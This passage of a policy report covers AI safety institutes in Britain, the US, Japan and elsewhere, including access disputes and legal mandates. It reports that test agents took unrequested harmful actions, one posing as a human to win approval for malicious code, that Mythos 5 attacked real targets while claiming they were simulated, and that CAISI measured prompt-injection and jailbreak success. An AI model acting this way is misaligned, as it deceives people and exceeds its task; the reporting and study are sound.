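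Kendall's letter also said that, according to AISI, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months rather than every eight. The Trends Report of December 2025 measured doubling in the length of some cyber tasks that a model can complete without human direction. These tasks become almost three times as long in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and eight times as long if it doubles every four. The difference matters for planning defences, but an eightfold increase in task length does not mean that models become eight times as capable in every respect.

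A second evaluation compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Withholding a dangerous closed model from the public may therefore give defenders about half a year before others can download something similar. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, so it can continue this kind of work even when it can't get access to closed ones.

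The third case began by accident during routine cyber tests in July 2026, when agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The Indian Express describes the worst incident, in which an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get a real person's approval for malicious code. The actions failed, and Narayan said that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". He also stressed that the public could not use the versions under test, which is a good argument for early access. But AISI, which disclosed the problem itself, also needed better containment, because its test environment had let the agents reach people outside the exercise.

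AISI's researchers then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original evaluation as a simulation, so that the model could repeat the attack without harming anyone. It was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and questioned it about which targets the exercise covered. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

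That second result is more troubling because a simple misunderstanding can't explain it. If the model had only mistaken real people for simulated ones, it should have made the same mistake when answering the direct questions. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was strongest in Mythos 5. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model's reasoning refers to a simulation. The cause remains uncertain because the study used simulated settings and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions.

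### Inspect

AISI has also spread its methods through Inspect, testing software it released for free in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow in attempting them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks on any model the tester chooses and records each step. Because the parts are separate, a laboratory in another country can take a British test, run it on a different model and examine the full record. Without a shared tool, two teams can get different results just because one gave the model more time or better instructions.

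Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. They think it could become the standard tool for governments, companies and auditors if Britain keeps paying for its development. Inspect is perhaps AISI's most durable product, since no developer or foreign government can take it back. But a foreign tester with Inspect still needs access to a model to run it on.

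### The access dispute of September and October 2026

AISI's position had begun to look insecure by the summer. In June the American government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off users abroad. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. AISI had already tested both models by then, but Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* concluded that a decision in Washington could quickly change which models Britain could use.

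On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. Within about a week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although similar American organisations had. It was apparently the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials told the newspaper they feared more American companies would become protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, and TNW said it had not independently verified the report.

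The British government neither denied the report nor criticised Anthropic. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it in Parliament on 9 September, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), so at least one leading American developer was still cooperating in early September.

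Members of Parliament were already asking questions about AI safety. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away. His letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), did not mention Mythos 5.1.

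On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American administration official. The official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and claimed that this had been American policy for every new frontier model.

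A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the American government and both companies. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and proposing a leading role for AISI. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

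The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the American government had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change.

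| Claim | On the record | From unnamed sources or a single newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI | No denial from the Cabinet Office; no explanation from Anthropic | Financial Times report |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office spokesperson | – |
| The White House asked for American review first | No public confirmation; the British government stressed cooperation | Two sources for Politico; a British official for Bloomberg |
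| The request explains the missing Mythos 5.1 test | Nothing | Stated by LBC without a named source |
| The White House reversed the request | No immediate comment from the White House or the companies | Telegraph report |
| Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal | Nothing | Telegraph report |

The connection between the request and Mythos 5.1 is plausible but unproven. If the senior American official was right that the policy applies to every new frontier model, it would cover both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which AISI did test before release. AISI's test of Astra could still fit that policy if American agencies had finished with the model in time, since the White House reportedly asked to go first and did not ask for a permanent ban. Anthropic may equally have had reasons of its own. Without an explanation from the company or the White House, outsiders can't tell whether the request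 or Anthropic's own reasons were the cause.

### Why access failed and how it returned

Critics of the voluntary system took the dispute as proof that the system does not work. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that waits for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led group of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

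Defenders can answer that the system was repaired quickly. A minister who knew whom to call in Washington apparently achieved in weeks what a treaty would have taken years to negotiate. The Americans also stood to lose from weaker testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so a model that skips the British tests may be tested less thoroughly overall.

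AISI may have been without access for longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give. Their figure is the time between the two newspaper reports, but the White House may have made its request before the first one. The reversal was reported 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. Three of the models in dispute had been on sale since 22 September. If AISI had not tested them before then, permission in October came too late for a pre-release test. At the current pace of releases, AISI could miss an entire generation of models in a few weeks without access.

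Personal contacts between testers and companies probably did not resolve the dispute. If the Telegraph's account is right, a minister persuaded another government to withdraw a request. The two governments had committed in September 2025 to advancing the partnership between their institutes, but that did not prevent the dispute. AISI's good relations with developers earned it access in ordinary times and may have made the companies willing to restore it, but they did not protect AISI once the developers' own government objected. The evidence therefore supports the critics' view that the arrangement is fragile and the defenders' view that it can recover. It would take several more releases to show whether the recovery lasts.

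### The case for a legal power

British law gives AISI no power to demand access to a model. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told the Commons business committee they would not release an unsafe model. The committee found, however, that companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It therefore recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill that would create a statutory power of access to models and require safety assessments before developers deploy high-risk systems.

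The committee wants a separate regulator, not AISI, to enforce these rules. The regulator could delay a release or stop dangerous training, while ministers would decide which risks are acceptable and AISI would supply the technical evidence. Company engineers are more likely to discuss a model's weaknesses frankly with scientists who can't fine them. Separating the roles would also ease the old worry that AISI's dependence on companies may bias its judgement.

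The government has so far preferred a lighter approach. When an MP argued that voluntary commitments were insufficient, a minister replied that existing regulations already apply to AI systems at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. Regulating at the point of use works fairly well for a chatbot that gives harmful advice, since a regulator can act against the service, but it helps much less with a model that does damage inside a developer's laboratory or one that anybody can copy after release.

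A better reply to the committee is that a British law would not have solved the problem of September 2026. Parliament can require a company to hand over a model as a condition of selling it in Britain. But if the American government forbids an American company to hand it over, the company is very unlikely to disobey its own government. It could comply with both governments by releasing the model later in Britain or not at all. The threat of losing British sales would be weakest for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to approved partners and could easily have kept out of the British market.

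Europe's experience also suggests that legislation does not bring quick access. Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act but tested Mythos 5 before its release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model only in September 2026, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act.

A statutory power would be more useful against a reluctant developer than against a foreign government's veto. It could set a minimum testing period, guarantee access to a version without safeguards, and require a company that refuses to give its reasons. Anthropic had no obligation to explain itself over Mythos 5.1, and that alone is a fair argument for legislation. Protection from a veto would need an agreement with the foreign government, and the United States has shown little interest in binding itself. Cavanaugh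 and Camilleri suggest that AISI should meanwhile depend less on early access, by helping British testing companies become trusted providers and by studying neglected problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Both measures would make AISI harder to exclude, but neither would enable it to warn a minister about a dangerous model before its release.

AISI's influence at home grew after the dispute. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the institute warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Reuters also quotes the institute's judgement that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham now wants Britain's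 G20 presidency to produce a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and his four proposed principles include independent checks on developers. According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, but they remain free to decline it.

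## The American institute and its changed mandate

In June 2026 President Trump put the security agencies in charge of the government's review of new American models, although CAISI was the obvious body to test them because it was already doing so under agreements with every leading American developer. The White House later reportedly asked to review new models before AISI did. CAISI has had three names since 2023 and has lost most of its original mission, but its budget is about the same as when it started.

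### Founding inside NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Two days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. The department set up the institute inside NIST to do much of this work. Neither the order nor any law created the institute, although in 2020 Congress had given NIST a general role in AI standards and measurement.

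Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute in its first full year, a small fraction of what Britain had set aside for its own. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, became the first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined two months later as head of AI safety.

The institute had so little money that it relied on outsiders for expertise. In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups. Members signed a research agreement and joined working groups on subjects such as red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a model to find its flaws. In return, members got an early say in guidelines that their customers might one day expect them to follow.

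### The agreements of August 2024

Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to report their safety tests to the government. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the requirement when it was about to take effect. But officials would see only the results of the companies' own tests. The institute needed a developer's consent to run its own tests on an unreleased model.

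OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on 29 August 2024 to let the institute's staff examine their major new models before and after release. Each company signed a memorandum that also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with the UK's AISI to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer. The announcement did not mention a minimum testing period, a penalty for refusing access, or any requirement that a company wait for the results, fix a fault or cancel a launch.

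### What the new administration kept

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty. In a second order, which Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* dates to 23 January, he told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute survived because its existence did not depend on Biden's order. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, and would continue as long as the companies and NIST both wanted them.

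Kelly left the institute in February. The administration kept the institute out of the Paris summit that month, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Newspapers predicted that NIST's planned layoffs of its most recent hires would hit the institute especially hard, since nearly everyone there was new. NIST did dismiss staff, but it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute. In March, Wired reported that a new agreement for consortium members no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias".

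Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep some kind of testing body. On 27 May he said that people needed somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later Axios reported that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so officials had apparently decided late to drop the word "safety".

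### The old and new missions compared

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI six tasks. The first institute's mission comes from the department's November 2023 announcement and a strategy the institute published in May 2024.

| Function | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on security; help for industry with voluntary standards | Continued, with less on safety |
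| Testing American models | Tests for risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons | Continued, with a narrower range of risks |
| AI-generated content | Standards for proving where content came from | No task | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assessment of "adversary" systems, their adoption abroad, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | New |
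| Work with other agencies | A joint task force on national security from November 2024 | Joint methods and tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Grew |
| International work | Cooperation on the science of AI safety | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation; American dominance of standards | Aim largely reversed |

The testing task changed least. Both versions of the institute relied on voluntary agreements, and the first had also studied cyberattacks and dangerous biology. The word "demonstrable" could still matter a good deal, because the risk that a model might one day escape its developer's control is harder to demonstrate in advance than a model's ability to find software flaws. A cautious official could read the clause as a reason to avoid research on that risk, although the list of risks begins with "such as" and so does not rule the research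 out.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote of a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. They were mostly describing different parts of the mission. The laboratory work continued, but its purpose changed, especially abroad, where officials who had been building a common science of safety were now supposed to protect American companies from foreign rules.

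CAISI has nevertheless stayed in the Network. NIST lists a set of key practices for measuring AI systems that the Network published after changing its name in December 2025. Membership fits CAISI's new mission because the Network compares test methods and does not make rules. Officials who want American methods to become the international standard also have a good reason to attend.

### What CAISI has tested

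Under its new mandate, CAISI has assessed Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid hostile instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

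These findings are useful to a company choosing a model. But the same office is also responsible for assessing the international competition and promoting American standards, so it has an interest in the result. Researchers elsewhere can check the work because the DeepSeek models are open-weight, which they can't do for a secret test of a closed American model.

NIST also lists later assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, along with guidance on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate models for USAi, a federal AI service. This could give CAISI some influence even without regulatory powers, because developers that want government customers have a reason to care about the results. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined,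 a non-profit that develops ways to study sensitive data without exposing it.

In May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with it, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the task force set up under Biden. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Anthropic did so while it was in court with the government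 over the Pentagon's decision in March to declare it a supply chain risk, which followed a dispute over autonomous weapons.

The consortium kept the word "safety" in its name longer than the institute did. NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium at the end of May 2026 and gave it six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to The National (2026). Its aims now include innovation and the adoption of AI. Companies that sell AI have reason to welcome these aims, which may appeal less to the civil society groups that joined to work on risk.

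### The security agencies take over the review

Anthropic's Mythos made model testing much more important to the White House, which turned out badly for CAISI. The trouble started when CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director in April 2026. Burns had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the post, but the White House forced him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him.

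On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected to it, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes. The order set up a review in several steps:

- Treasury, the Department of War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for a model's hacking abilities, along with a threshold.
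- The NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".
- Developers of covered models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, as National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.
- The government and the developer choose trusted partners who get the model early, so that they can repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

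NIST has only a consulting role in this process. The order forbids any compulsory licence, so a developer can still refuse a review, as it could under the 2024 agreements. The order did change which officials run the review and how much the public learns about it.

About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. The report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said the White House also made CAISI remove its announcement of the three new agreements. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who said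 that tests were continuing inside the government, so the restrictions seem to have affected CAISI's publishing more than its testing.

CAISI was still involved in that month's dispute over the Commerce Department's export restrictions on Anthropic's models. Fall was in talks with the company's executives about restoring access, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. But he resigned in July, after three months in the job. A department official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI on an acting basis since.

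The White House finalised the voluntary tests in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the public can't know which agency runs the tests or what happens after a bad result. Without the framework, outsiders can't establish exactly how much of the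 review CAISI still carries out.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton with three other officials. Judging by the posts listed in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, none of the four comes from the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, and CAISI was soon renamed again to match, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming was almost purely cosmetic.

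More seriously, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The budget has not grown so far, and the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at about one-eighth of AISI's.

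The centre has not entirely stopped publishing its research, although the same article says it has. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, more than two months after the reported order to stop. NIST has also published guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. The order may have been temporary, or it may have applied mainly to American models. The second explanation would fit the administration's interests, since a critical report on a Chinese model causes it no trouble with American companies. But the evidence is inconclusive, and NIST also lists recent joint work with AISI.

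### No basis in statute

Congress has funded the institute without giving it a permanent legal basis. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 that would have provided one, and more than 60 companies and organisations asked Congress to complete the legislation, but neither bill became law. According to Tom's Hardware, lawmakers had introduced further drafts by May 2026 but passed none. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was still calling for a permanent unit within NIST when Fall resigned. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law since.

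A statute could have prevented some of what happened. It could require CAISI to publish its unclassified findings, set the director's qualifications and term, and leave any change to its mission to Congress. It could not stop a president from ignoring CAISI or giving the NSA a parallel task, and it would not guarantee funding, because Congress decides spending separately.

### Fragile body, durable function

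A common argument for giving CAISI a basis in law is that an institute founded by executive decision is fragile, and CAISI's history mostly supports it. Without any change in the law, a cabinet secretary rewrote its mission in a press release, the White House removed a director within days, and officials told its staff to stop publishing. But the British institute was also founded by executive decision and has no statute of its own, and it has kept most of its work and gained money under prime ministers of both main parties. The lack of a statute left CAISI exposed, but the damage came from an administration that distrusted the institute's original purpose and later wanted closer control of its work.

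Good evidence also supports the argument that CAISI's technical core survived because governments with opposite aims both found it useful. Biden's officials wanted tests to make AI safer, and Trump's wanted them to protect national security and compare American models with Chinese ones. Both needed people who could measure what a model can do. The number of developers with agreements rose from two to five under the Trump administration, even though it had dropped the word "safety". Industry support may have mattered as much, though. OpenAI defended CAISI inside the administration, and companies would generally rather deal with one familiar group of scientists than with several security agencies.

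The usefulness of CAISI's testing did more to preserve the testing than to preserve the institute. While evaluations seemed a minor technical matter, the White House left them to CAISI, a small civilian office. After Mythos showed that a model could be a serious cyber weapon, larger agencies wanted the work, and CAISI lacked the budget and legal standing to resist them. AI companies may also need CAISI less, since Anthropic and OpenAI now promote independent evaluation firms, whose access they can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if developers choose their own evaluators. CAISI's best answer would be to publish results about American models that their developers would rather keep private.

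## Institutes promised by other governments

Ten of the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent now have a public body for AI safety, and only Italy's position is unclear. But that count includes Britain and the United States, and most of the other bodies are far smaller than AISI. Some governments renamed existing offices. In April 2026, Japanese officials concluded that their institute could not yet test models by itself.

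### Dates, money and staff

Governments have been readier to publish budgets than staff numbers. "Not found" marks each missing entry.

| Body | Promise | Link to a summit | Opening | Legal form | Budget | Staff | Earliest technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (J-AISI) | December 2023 | A month after Bletchley | February 2024 | Secretariat inside a public IT agency | ¥380m, then ¥8.8bn, in extra budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025 | 31, some part-time | Guide to red-teaming, 2024 |
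| Singapore | May 2024 | Same month as Seoul | May 2024; the centre dates from 2022 | University centre | S$10m a year | Not found | Report on multilingual testing, June 2025 |
| Canada | April 2024 | Month before Seoul | November 2024 | Office in the industry ministry | C$50m over five years | Not found | Not found |
| South Korea | May 2024 | Host's pledge at Seoul | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute | 10–20bn won a year (tentative) | At least 30 planned | Not found |
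| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Ten days before Paris | January 2025 | Grouping of existing bodies | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| EU AI Office | Plans from 2021 | None | Early 2024 | Part of the European Commission, with legal powers | €46.5m to set up | About 60 (Japanese estimate) | Code of practice, July 2025 |
| Australia | November 2025 | None direct | 2026 | Unit in the industry department | A$29.9m over four years | Not found | Not found |
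| India | January 2025 | Eleven days before Paris | Not found | Hub with partner universities | ₹200m (possible first budget) | Not found | Not found |
| Kenya | Not found | Joined the Network in 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods and kinds of work. The EU's set-up money went to a body with many duties besides safety, while Singapore's funding began before its centre became a safety institute. The estimate of the EU's staff is second-hand, from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

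Governments that made a definite promise of their own to set up an institute usually kept it quickly. Japan took about two months, South Korea six and Canada seven. Each had already decided which ministry or research institute would be responsible, a detail that no summit text included.

### Counting the Seoul signatories

The eleven signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. In the text, which the UK government published, they "commend the collective work to create or expand" public institutions for AI safety. None promised to found one, and they set no deadline or budget. The count below therefore measures what governments did after praising this work, which is a looser test than whether they kept a promise.

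Four signatories had such a body before the summit. Britain, the United States and Japan had institutes, and the EU had its AI Office, though the Commission was still organising it. Six more followed, beginning with Singapore, which gave an existing research centre the role in the same month as the summit. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, France created INESIA in January 2025, and Australia and Germany followed in 2026, about two years after signing.

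Italy is the only signatory without a confirmed institute, so at most one signatory never created one. Italy was not among the ten Network members that the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed in July, but an Italian agency may still do the same work.

Germany was missing from the list too. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handled some of these tasks before 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. The German institute had not yet opened when J-AISI drew up its list, but this only partly explains Germany's absence, because Kenya is a member and has apparently never announced an institute. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement either. The United States, which led the launch of the Network, included Kenya among the first members in 2024, and Kenya is still the only African member. A government could sign the statement, found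 an institute or join the Network without doing the other two.

### Japan's coordinating office

J-AISI has a small secretariat and involves twelve ministries and agencies, along with five public research and technology organisations. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy, and a committee chaired by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, reviews individual projects. Murakami is also a senior executive at the insurer Sompo. J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and says that it is hard to respond quickly because its many partners each have their own rules for handling information.

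J-AISI's main products are guides for companies. Its most technical product so far is a free software tool published in September 2025. The institute had already written guides on what to check in an AI system and how to attack one to find its flaws. Companies found these hard to use because they still had to turn general advice into test questions and data. The tool supplies both, so a company can run a first test on its own product and then adapt the questions to its business. In October, J-AISI brought together about ten companies to report what the tool lacked, and it planned to start making improvements in the 2026 fiscal year.

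This work is useful to a firm that wants to sell a chatbot to a hospital, but it is quite different from AISI's tests of whether an unreleased model can break into a network.

Japanese Cabinet Office officials wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. NEC and other contractors had built a tool for detecting harmful output, which J-AISI then published under its own name. This appears to be the same tool that J-AISI says it developed. J-AISI also supplied foreign partners with datasets that another institute had made. It did not check models for hidden backdoors or test whether a model was trying to steer its users' opinions. The officials blamed a shortage of staff and money.

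Japan's extra budget for fiscal 2025 gave J-AISI ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times as much as the previous year's extra budget did. At the exchange rate the officials used, that is about $59 million, nearly six times the annual budget of the American institute. But some of it pays for research on robot safety at another public laboratory. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), Japan's economy ministry (METI) planned to contract out part of the work on tools and benchmarks to private companies. Its targets for that project include one guide, one tool for testing the risks of AI agents and three datasets. Contractors can deliver all of these without improving J-AISI's own ability to judge a model.

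Staff are harder to get. Prime Minister Takaichi asked in December 2025 for an institute of 200 people, to match Britain's. The Cabinet Office's roadmap for J-AISI provides for 60 people within a year and 100 within three, which is half her target. Civil-service pay rules make it difficult to hire specialists. A committee of the governing party proposed letting the institute pay more than civil-service rates, and the Cabinet Office asked other ministries to lend about 13 officials in the meantime. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet renewed the promise of a substantial expansion, as Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports.

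Officials also want J-AISI to build its own test environment and check new frontier models for dangerous uses, starting with those from companies that have signed memoranda with it. Anthropic signed one in October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists the memorandum's main points as sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and exchanging views on the technology, and does not include pre-release access among them.

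### Institutes hosted by researchers

Singapore took the simpler course of making an existing research centre its national AI safety institute, in May 2024. The Digital Trust Centre had opened at Nanyang Technological University in June 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit. Araujo and colleagues put its set-up funding at $37 million but could not establish, a few months after the change, whether it had become a body similar to the British institute. A university can employ researchers on academic terms and publish their results without turning them into government policy. But it is further from ministers and from classified information, which would matter when testing for dangerous cyber abilities.

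The institute works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that turns research into advice for industry. The agency's Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge shows what this arrangement can add. In the first round, in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to repeat cultural stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. Such a test needs local knowledge more than expensive computers. A British tester may not notice that an answer in Thai or Vietnamese is insulting. J-AISI took part again in January 2026 and invited Japanese security companies, which gained experience in attacking models.

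The agency is responsible for the challenge, so it is difficult to tell how much the institute contributed. This is a general problem with hosted institutes, because the partners do real work but might have done it without the institute.

Canada's institute is an office in the industry ministry, and its research partner is CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with links to many universities. South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. That gave it engineers and buildings from the start, though not necessarily specialists in frontier models.

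India chose a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central office gives projects to universities, companies and other partners. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced it on 30 January 2025 and wanted research based on Indian data and on the country's social and linguistic diversity. Araujo and colleagues had suggested a few months earlier that a second wave of institutes might combine safety with innovation and the benefits of AI, and that this could appeal to developing countries. India's plan fits that description well. The model will work only if the hub has enough expertise to choose good projects and enough money to pay for them, and its first budget may have been as little as ₹200 million, or roughly $2 million.

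### The EU AI Office

The European Union started with legislation. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission's technology department, supervises the developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and require changes if a model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk to society. A developer that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

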